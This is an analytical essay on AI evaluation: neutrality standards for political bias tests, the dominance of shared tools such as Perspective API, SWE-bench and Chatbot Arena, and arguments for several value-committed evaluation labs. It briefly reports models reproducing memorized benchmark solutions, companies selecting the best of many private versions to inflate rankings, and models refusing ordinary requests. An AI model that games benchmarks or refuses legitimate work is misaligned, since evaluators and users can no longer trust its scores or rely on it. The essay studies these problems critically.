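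Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation of neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on users' control, but it is the opposite of reflective neutrality, since a model that gives a Texan and a Californian the same answer about gun control can't also mirror the politics of each. Developers therefore can't approach true neutrality just by adding more of these techniques.

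An evaluator has to decide which approximation of neutrality suits which question. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to present several sides of ordinary political questions but to answer directly about universal rights, which they took from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several sides on universal rights 68.8% of the time, which they counted as a departure from the behaviour they wanted. Most people would agree that a model shouldn't offer the case for slavery. But the declaration also includes rights to social security and medical care, and a libertarian could fairly say that these are ordinary political questions. Fisher and colleagues call their choices subjective.

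The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the answers, and GPT-4o also came closest to the study's standard. Two people checked 15 answers from each dataset, with an agreement rate of 75%. A second grader from another company would have made the ranking easier to trust, though the overlap doesn't show that GPT-4o favoured itself.

Later tests also use different standards for different questions. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models handle news, uses a flowchart to sort prompts by type. A model may argue one side if the user asked it to, but it should correct a false premise in a loaded question and give a balanced answer to a question about what ought to happen. A companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), calls a pass "approximate neutrality" and does not claim that its standards are the only or best ones. Readers can work out what this modest label means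 from the rules.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to judge how neutral the two encyclopedias' articles were. The original instructions defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the wording made little difference, but the models may well have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training and applied it even without the definition.

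### Asking both sides

An evaluator could let people who disagree judge whether an answer is balanced, instead of defining balance herself. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, an AI model should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, with the same percentage approving on each side. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their view, even if they disagree with it or would prefer one that takes their side.

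Suppose that a model could give three answers to a question about gun control, and that a survey finds these approval rates:

| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 66% | 64% |

Maximum equal approval selects answer C, although A has the highest average approval, at 70%, and B has equal approval from both groups. The rule first discards any answer if another does better with one group and no worse with the other. This removes B, because C does better with both groups. The rule then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' approval rates. The gap is 2 points for C and 50 for A.

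Pursuing equality can lower approval in one group by much more than it raises it in the other. If the best available answers had approval rates of 80% and 70%, or 71% and 71%, the rule would select the second, a loss of nine points for one group and a gain of one for the other. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the groups. If supporters of stricter laws made up 80% of the population, 85% of everyone surveyed would approve of A and only about 66% of C, but C would still win. Whether that protects a minority or gives it too much weight is a political question.

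The result also depends on which groups the evaluator includes. Suppose a third group wants to abolish all gun laws, and only 20% of its members approve of C. Another answer, D, has approval rates of 52%, 50% and 50% in the three groups. C easily beats D when only the first two groups count, but D wins when all three do because its largest gap in approval between groups is only 2 points. Stray would include groups whose views are widely held or affect many people, and thinks evaluators may be able to handle only three to five groups. He calls this choice perhaps the hardest part of the proposal and admits that someone could exploit it by making a fringe view look popular.

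### When one side has its facts wrong

Approval rates are a poor way to settle factual questions such as the shape of the earth. Stray says it would be tiresome for a model to constantly hedge such a well-supported fact, but that it should give a flat-earther the best arguments for and against his view. He hopes the better arguments will win. He also expects people on both sides to disapprove of answers with bad evidence if they care about accuracy.

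People can care about accuracy and still be wrong about what is accurate. Someone who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism may consider a correction unfair, and an evaluator trying to raise that person's approval could reward a model for leaving the correction out. Giving a flat-earther a different answer than other users get also abandons uniform neutrality.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoid most of this problem by limiting the standard to disputes about values. They ask whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, not whether the climate is changing. This is sensible, but it doesn't completely separate values from facts, since someone who thinks the climate isn't changing will probably judge an answer about carbon taxes differently.

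The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and generated 1,600 answers. Some came from five leading models without special instructions, and others were written to favour one side or to balance both by giving each a short paragraph. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. Every issue had an answer that got high approval from both sides, most often a balanced one. The two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The models' answers without special instructions leaned liberal, except for Grok's.

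This is good evidence that developers can get much closer to neutrality, in this sense, without making answers that nobody likes, though it covers only Americans and these issues. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", even though Stray had earlier stressed the difference between wanting an answer and finding it fair. The study also asked about fairness and several other qualities, and the ratings were all strongly correlated, so the choice of statement made little difference. That may be because people don't distinguish a fair answer from one they like.

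### Could two neutrality tests disagree about the same model?

In autumn 2025, two developers published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI compared only its own models, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, two of which scored 0.107 and 0.138.

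Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one to write an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend the Republican alternative. Its main measure, even-handedness, is whether the model helps both sides equally well.

A model that enthusiastically adopted every user's politics could score very well on Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, because it would treat both sides alike. OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying users' views. A model that calmly presented both sides but consistently gave liberal arguments a little more detail would score lower than the first on even-handedness and could easily score higher on OpenAI's test. Both models are hypothetical, and no published results compare the same set of competing models on both tests.

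In Anthropic's results, the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 depends on the measure. Gemini ranked first on even-handedness with 97%, and Llama ranked last with 66%. But Llama acknowledged opposing views 31% of the time, more often than Gemini did. A buyer who wants equal help for both parties would choose Gemini, while one who wants counterarguments in each answer has some reason to prefer Llama.

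Refusals can cause an even bigger disagreement. Both companies penalise models for declining political requests without good reason. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a scale on which zero means a model treated paired topics symmetrically. By that wording alone, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Anthropic had an interest in Claude doing well, but its evaluation didn't rank Claude first. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% on even-handedness, slightly below Gemini and Grok 4 and above GPT-5, which scored 89%. However, Claude ran with its system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), which included directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic discloses this and says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so part of Claude's lead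 over GPT-5 may come from the instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with it about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models' agreement makes simple favouritism less likely, but two graders can agree because they have the same slant. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque and for reducing politics to a contest between American liberals and conservatives. The first criticism doesn't fit Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions, but the second does, as Anthropic says its test mainly covers American politics.

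### The government's version of neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) orders US agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

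This standard differs from the companies' tests in two ways. It concerns what developers intended, so a model that leans left by accident might comply and still score badly on OpenAI's or Anthropic's test. It also lets developers comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt. Fisher and colleagues would call this kind of disclosure system transparency. A model with an open, deliberate slant could therefore satisfy this part of the order while failing both companies' tests.

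The order cites one side's ideas as an example of dogma and none of the other side's. It counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI when they appear in AI models, although researchers study both empirically. Its defenders can say that the examples reflect the models' failings. The order mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. These cases are a good reason to look hard for left-wing bias, but they don't explain why the rule should single out left-wing ideas, since a rule against all dogmas would already cover them.

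*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's guidance to agencies, repeats the principle but leaves out "such as DEI". It requires vendors to supply documents such as usage policies and lets agencies ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. It doesn't choose a test or set a pass mark, so a vendor could presumably submit whichever test made its model look best, and an official would have to decide whether that was good enough. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own buyers.

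The swap that Anthropic uses on models also works on rules. If supporters of the order would object to a version that banned "ideological dogmas such as nationalism", the original wording isn't even-handed. The guidance's wording passes this test because it names no dogma. Officials still have to decide what counts as one, so the rule isn't value-free, but neither a progressive nor a conservative vendor would find their own side named as the problem.

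## What is gained and lost when one toolset dominates?

If two vendors use different bias tests, an official may have no way to compare their results. The obvious remedy is to make both vendors run the same test. Researchers and journalists also want comparable scores, which is largely why evaluators come to rely on the same few benchmarks, harnesses and scoring methods.

### How a tool becomes the standard

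Perspective API is an online service that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and looked at why it had spread so widely. It launched at a good time, because online abuse was rising and Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. It gained credibility from Google's name and from the New York Times, which adopted a moderation tool built with Jigsaw.

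Perspective then spread further because it was already widely used. Researchers built it into RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that measures how readily language models produce toxic text, and into HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with the published results had to use Perspective as well. Hartmann and colleagues think researchers adopted it because it was an established point of reference, not necessarily because it was the most valid tool. In realistic tests, it detected hate speech better than academic models did, but it still performed very poorly.

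Leaderboards, buyers and laws can all strengthen a standard. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) say that leaderboards make models easier to compare and that people rely on benchmark results to design, buy and oversee AI systems. *The Benchmark Trap* interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring companies to benchmark the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. A law can favour a benchmark without naming it, because a company that must convince a regulator will probably pick a test the regulator already knows.

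### Sharing software, tasks or verdicts

Evaluators can share only the software that runs their tests, or they can also share the tasks and even the criteria for a good answer.

Inspect is the best example of shared software. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, released it as open-source code in May 2024. It handles the prompts, the tools a model can use, the scoring and the records of each run. A companion project offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, saying Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect.

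The savings matter most to small groups, which would otherwise spend much of their money on infrastructure. Shared software also makes results easier to compare and repeat. A model's score depends on its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so two evaluators who use the same code have one less reason to disagree. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, another open-source framework, gives each task a version number that contributors raise whenever a change would affect results, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same test. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, so a bug in it is more likely to be noticed than one in code that only one team sees.

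But until someone notices a bug, it can affect every group that uses the software, and their matching results will look like independent confirmation. Software also makes some studies much easier than others. Inspect is very useful for testing whether an AI agent can break into a server, but much less useful for spending a year watching how teachers use a chatbot, which is closer to the kind of study that Schwartz and colleagues want more of.

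These risks are fairly mild, because sharing Inspect doesn't commit anyone to a view of what a model should do. A Christian lab and a secular one could both run it with their own tasks and scoring rules. If AISI stopped maintaining the code, others could take it over. Sharing tasks is riskier, since every evaluator then inherits the same faulty questions. When evaluators share verdicts, they also inherit someone else's value judgements.

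### One company's idea of toxicity

Perspective supplied verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Its public definition called a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, but the people who labelled its training data were told they could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

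The scores had serious biases. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Researchers later found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, while missing a lot of hatred aimed at minorities. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who had labelled the text.

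Jigsaw also retrained the model without reliably telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how this affected published results. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models on HELM's toxicity benchmark, though those models hadn't changed. Some updating was reasonable, since slurs change, but a researcher who compared a new model's score with one from an old paper could easily mistake a change in Jigsaw's model for progress.

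The worst problem arose because some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, and evaluators then used it to grade the finished models. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags many harmless sentences in African-American English. The developer deletes them, so the model learns less of the dialect and rarely writes in it. The model then scores well on Perspective, partly because of the deletion. An evaluator with a different measure of toxicity might catch the mistake.

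Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that, outside researchers won't be able to re-run the studies that depended on it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will let people examine its past behaviour but not score new text. Jigsaw could have handed the service to another organisation, as Meta did in 2022 when it gave Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

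Switching to another tool may not remove the errors. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has a name that always points to the latest version, so its scores can change just as Perspective's did. Hartmann and colleagues qualify their own criticism by noting that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, and that tools nobody can inspect may be worse.

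### The coding test that failed correct answers

SWE-bench is a set of programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on this version quickly became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) also links the benchmark to the company's safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks without help counts towards a model's risk level.

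Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers at OpenAI examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests, for instance, required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

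OpenAI deliberately examined the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, just above the best model's 80.9%. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from faults in the test.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on the project's release notes from its training data. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. So faulty tests lowered scores while memorization raised them, and readers couldn't separate the two effects from the total alone.

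An evaluator who distrusted a company's score could have rerun the benchmark with better software, but she would still have been using the same faulty tests. The errors also mattered for safety, because a test that rejects correct work can hide a risky ability.

One advantage of shared public tasks is that anyone could have done this audit. Still, it came 18 months after the release, and from a company with the money to hire teams of engineers. OpenAI also competes with the other companies whose scores it questioned, although it had created the benchmark and its own models were among those it found had memorized answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed" too.

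OpenAI recommended that everyone move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems. In eight months, the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both benchmarks take their problems from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The new dominant benchmark was built in much the same way as the old one, so it had much the same fault.

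### Unequal practice on the leading ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns millions of these contests into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and concluded that the Arena favoured a few large companies.

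"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models in a single month before it released Llama 4. The worry is that a company can raise its score just by choosing the best of many versions. If 27 equally good versions are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the best score will average about 20 points above their true level through luck alone.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, says that the policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the Arena had room for, and that big companies submit more because they build more. By LMArena's calculation, the boost from luck is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

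New votes can correct for luck, but some of the advantage may be permanent. If voters like long, cheerful answers, a company with 27 tries can find the version that is best at giving them, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena replies that a benchmark is meant to find the best model. This is true if the reader wants to know which model Arena voters prefer, but much less true if she wants to know which one gives sound legal advice. The programmer Simon Willison, responding to the Arena's posts on social media, complained that they didn't address companies' freedom to choose the best of dozens of private versions.

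The two sides also argued about data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, and that the critics had counted only the fully open-source ones. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so this disagreement is mostly about what to call "open".

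LMArena accepts that it shows the best models more often, and says this gives visitors better answers. The practice also gives the leading companies more of the prompts and votes that could help them stay ahead. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help by training a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena prompts helps a lot with similar prompts, but the model may not have gained as much with human voters because, as LMArena points out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge.

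Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. It didn't promise to publish the scores of the private versions, which was the critics' first recommendation.

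Several of the critics disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI. Cohere's researchers say they launched private versions only to study the effect. The critics' stake in the outcome is a good reason to check their figures. LMArena disputes several of them in its reply but does not deny Meta's 27 versions.

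### Poor measurement or injustice?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that cases like these belong to a larger pattern in which benchmarks concentrate power. They use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and they find four of its forms in AI evaluation:

- **Exploitation.** Many researchers work to raise scores on the same benchmarks, while rich companies are best placed to turn the results into products and publicity.
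- **Marginalisation.** People who lack computing power, or who work on less widely supported languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness.** Researchers can enter the competition and users can read the scores, but few of them can change the rules.
- **Cultural imperialism.** One group's idea of a good answer becomes everyone's standard and starts to look neutral.

Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable injustice because powerful companies could change the system and don't. They don't claim that anyone designed the system to do this.

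Evidence that benchmarks measure badly, such as their weak definitions, doesn't show that they oppress anyone. The coding problem that required an unmentioned function name was unfair to any model that hadn't seen the answer, whoever had built it, but it didn't burden any social group. And an accurate test can be unjust, since it might measure something that only three companies in the world can afford to compete at.

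Much of the evidence in *The Benchmark Trap* is of this kind, but some concerns misconduct by particular companies. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks. That would be unfair to competitors, but it is closer to ordinary cheating than to a harm that arises when everyone behaves reasonably.

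The case that dominance is unjust is stronger where the same people keep bearing the errors or burdens. Perspective's mistakes fell heavily on gay people and on speakers of African-American English, and using its scores to filter training data could make later models worse for those groups. The Arena's visitors provide free labour, and Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the resulting data went to companies that keep their models closed. The visitors get free use of good models in return, so this isn't obviously exploitation. But Singh and colleagues suggest simple reforms, such as publishing every score and allowing each company perhaps three private versions at a time. If such reforms would work, some of the inequality is avoidable, though here it is mainly the Arena's operator who has the power to remove it.

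Branford and Kraft say that benchmarks help to keep poorer labs at the edge of the field, but they don't compare this with how those labs would do without benchmarks. They might do even worse. An unknown company can use a public benchmark to show that its model is good. Without such tests, buyers would have to rely on reputation, which would favour Google. Branford and Kraft reject the objection that some research is simply expensive, calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy created by the benchmark system. They may be right, but they don't show that another system of evaluation would make the research cheaper. Their evidence supports the claims that benchmarks generally measure poorly and that they do unequal harm in some cases, but it doesn't yet show that benchmark culture as a whole holds weaker groups back.

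### Several scores instead of a ranking

Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, offer a way to keep shared standards without declaring a single winner. They want evaluators to group benchmarks into suites, each for a particular kind of system and task, and to report the scores separately.

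Their reason is that fairness tests can legitimately conflict. Some blind people want automatic image descriptions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps describe the scene. Some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing their gender at all. One benchmark could reward accurate guesses and another could reward not guessing, but an average of the two scores would be useless to both groups. With separate scores, the developers of a tool for blind users and an image search engine could choose different models, and each could explain why.

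Because researchers use leaderboards to judge progress, Wang and colleagues propose another way to judge it, by asking whether a new method lets developers control a trade-off that they couldn't control before. They would still allow a ranking for a single, well-understood use if its makers explain why they need it and which values they put first. They set these conditions because people tend to remember a ranking and forget its caveats.

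Existing evaluation suites aren't good enough. Several test the fairness of written answers with multiple-choice questions, although a model's choices don't reliably predict what it will write. Suites also concentrate on a few harms, such as stereotyping, and often include whatever benchmarks were convenient. An official who has to buy one model will still need to weigh the scores against one another herself.

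Even with a suite of evaluations, everyone may still rely on the same tool's scores. HELM, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of a suite, though not an ideal one, covers many subjects and metrics. But it took its toxicity scores from Perspective, so when Jigsaw retrained Perspective, HELM's toxicity ranking of 37 models became out of date.

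## Why might several labs with declared values do better than one?

HELM's toxicity ranking went out of date because its makers had relied on one company's idea of toxicity. A second evaluator with a different idea of toxicity might have noticed what Perspective was getting wrong. One can turn this thought into a general argument for having several value-committed labs:

1. Every evaluator's values affect its work.
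2. When one evaluator dominates, few people can see which of its results depend on its values.
3. Labs with different values make different mistakes.
4. If the labs declare their values, other people know where to look for those mistakes.
5. So several labs with declared values will find more of the truth than one dominant evaluator.

The first premise is true of an evaluator's choice of subject, definitions and cases, but it matters much less for grading maths answers. A second lab that reruns a maths test may catch a bug, but its political values won't help it do so.

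### Why a lone evaluator's values are hard to see

A dominant evaluator can obscure how its values affect its results without meaning to. Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity, but a reader who has only one score can't tell how much that score depends on the definition. Desai and colleagues found that tests of bias often rank the same models differently, which they could discover only because several such tests existed. A single test's ranking would have looked like a plain fact about the models.

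John Stuart Mill made a similar case for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains that he thought people need criticism because they are fallible and a single point of view usually gives them only part of the truth. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, not only from their own teachers. A secular evaluator can try to imagine what a devout Muslim would dislike about her test, but she will probably think of the objections she already knows how to answer.

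Mill's point requires people with different beliefs, but they need not work in separate organisations. A large evaluator could hire a Muslim, a libertarian and a trade unionist to attack its drafts. This would be cheaper than founding three labs, though the director could overrule all three before anyone outside heard their objections.

On Helen Longino's account of objectivity, evidence supports a conclusion only given some background assumptions. For example, an evaluator who takes a model's refusals as evidence that it is safe assumes that attackers' requests will roughly resemble those in her test. People who share an assumption seldom notice that they are making it, which helps explain why outsiders notice assumptions that insiders miss. This is why, according to Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science*, mixed communities have a better chance of being objective than uniform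 ones.

Longino thinks a community needs more than a mixture of people, and she sets four conditions for it. It needs established places for criticism, and its members have to change their views in response to good criticism. Critics and the people they criticize must appeal to shared public standards. Finally, qualified people should have equal intellectual authority, though she calls this equality "tempered" because knowledge and skill still count.

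The argument over Chatbot Arena met some of Longino's conditions. LMArena answered its critics in public, promised some changes, and argued from the same kinds of figures as they did. But it kept control of the private scores and the rules, so the two sides had far from equal authority. Five labs that never read one another's work would meet these conditions less well, even if their values differed widely.

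### Three labs and one hazard

The third premise, about different mistakes, is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that three labs test AI models for a dangerous ability, and that each lab misses it in 30% of the models that have it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that the labs share a blind spot. In 20% of cases, none of them can detect the ability, perhaps because they all use a harness that lacks a tool the model would need to show it. Each lab still misses 30% overall, so it must miss 12.5% of the remaining cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). If the labs' errors are independent in those remaining cases, the chance that all three miss is

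0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%

Each lab is exactly as good as before, but together they miss more than seven times as many dangerous models.

Adding more labs with this blind spot hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would still miss 20% of dangerous models. A less accurate lab can help far more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a fourth lab joins the three and misses half of all dangerous models, but its errors are independent of theirs. The share that all four miss falls to about 10%.

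More labs also raise more false alarms. If each lab wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and these errors are independent too, at least one lab will flag a safe model 27% of the time. How much this matters depends on what it takes to trigger a warning:

| Who must flag the model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, working alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three labs | 2.7% | 27.1% |
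| At least two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

Someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm should act on any one lab's warning, as in the second row of the table. Majority voting produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single lab, but it loses most of the reduction in misses that comes from acting on any warning. The labs could also treat a warning as a reason to investigate. If one lab flags a model and shows the others its records, they may find out whether the problem is real. They could then keep most of the reduction in misses with fewer false alarms.

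### Do different values produce different errors?

The calculation depends only on how the labs' errors are related, so it supports value-committed labs only if different values lead to different errors.

Several labs with different declared values should do better than one when a problem goes unnoticed because evaluators never thought to look for it. People test for what they worry about. A lab run by gay people would probably have tried the sentence "I am a gay man" on a toxicity detector early on, and a lab run by biologists would soon notice if a model refused ordinary laboratory questions.

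But many errors have little to do with anyone's values. A Christian lab and a secular one that both used SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have marked the same correct programs as wrong, because the hidden tests were faulty. If both labs used the same language model as a judge, they would also repeat its mistakes. Two labs with the same politics could make quite different errors if one ran trials with human participants and the other used automated tests.

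The closest evidence suggests that differences in method matter. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format did more than a shared subject to make benchmarks rank models alike. Their study didn't group evaluators by moral or political views, so it can't show how much values matter. But it does suggest that a funder who wants labs to make independent errors should ask applicants about their evaluation harness and graders before asking about their values.

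The example of the three labs also assumes that they agree about what counts as a hazard. Labs with different values often won't. Suppose that a bank uses an AI model to predict which customers will fail to repay a loan, and that the two groups below have 100 customers each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who will fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 40 | 16 |
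| Customers who will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the customers the model flags will fail to repay, so one lab could call the model fair because its flags are equally accurate for each group. Another lab could call it unfair because it wrongly flags 20% of the reliable customers in group A and only 5% of those in group B. No model can satisfy both labs and also flag the same share of non-payers in each group, unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) discusses several mathematical results of this kind.

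Neither lab has made a mistake, so they can't correct each other, and agreement from a third lab wouldn't settle the matter. A reader who has both results learns two facts about the model instead of one. Dai and Xiao think evaluators should keep conflicting measures for this reason. Each measure represents a moral view that some people hold, and dropping it leaves those people out. They add that a concept such as fairness has no single defining feature, so each measure captures only part of it.

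Dai and Xiao go too far when they recommend including every possible measure of a concept, because some measures are bad. The accuracy score on BBQ is presented as a measure of bias but behaves more like a test of reasoning, which makes it a poor measure of bias whatever a community's values are. The conflicts between measures may also be milder in practice than in theory. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, who allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that roughly satisfied several definitions of fairness at once.

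### What a declaration tells a critic

The fourth premise is that declared values help other people find mistakes. Research on antipsychotic drugs gives some support for this, because Heres and colleagues knew who had paid for each trial, so they knew which drug's doses to check. Critics can use a lab's declared values in the same way. If a lab says it fears bioterrorism most, a critic might start by checking whether it tested any harmless requests.

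A declaration also helps readers decide how far to rely on a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt holds that anyone who relies on another researcher's result trusts her to have weighed false alarms against misses as they would have. If a lab declares that it considers a miss much worse than a false alarm, a reader who considers them equally bad will know that the lab may issue a warning even when danger is unlikely.

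A lab that only calls itself humanist or conservative tells its readers much less. Dung criticises a set of principles for alignment research that asks AI systems to uphold "universally acknowledged norms and values", because this doesn't show what people disagree about. He also points out that people aren't always conscious of their value judgements, so researchers should examine one another's assumptions as well as their own. Such scrutiny matters because a lab can't declare values it hasn't noticed. Dung adds that being transparent about an unreasonable value doesn't make it reasonable.

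Dung proposes changing who does the research. A few similar, profit-seeking companies do most of the leading work on alignment, and he would like public money to support universities and nonprofits, including some in other countries and cultures. He thinks this variety would help even if no kind of institution were better than the rest. He also thinks that researchers may, within limits, work from personal values that the public doesn't share. This would allow value-committed labs, but his advice doesn't require founding a lab around a religion or a political cause.

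### Dividing the work

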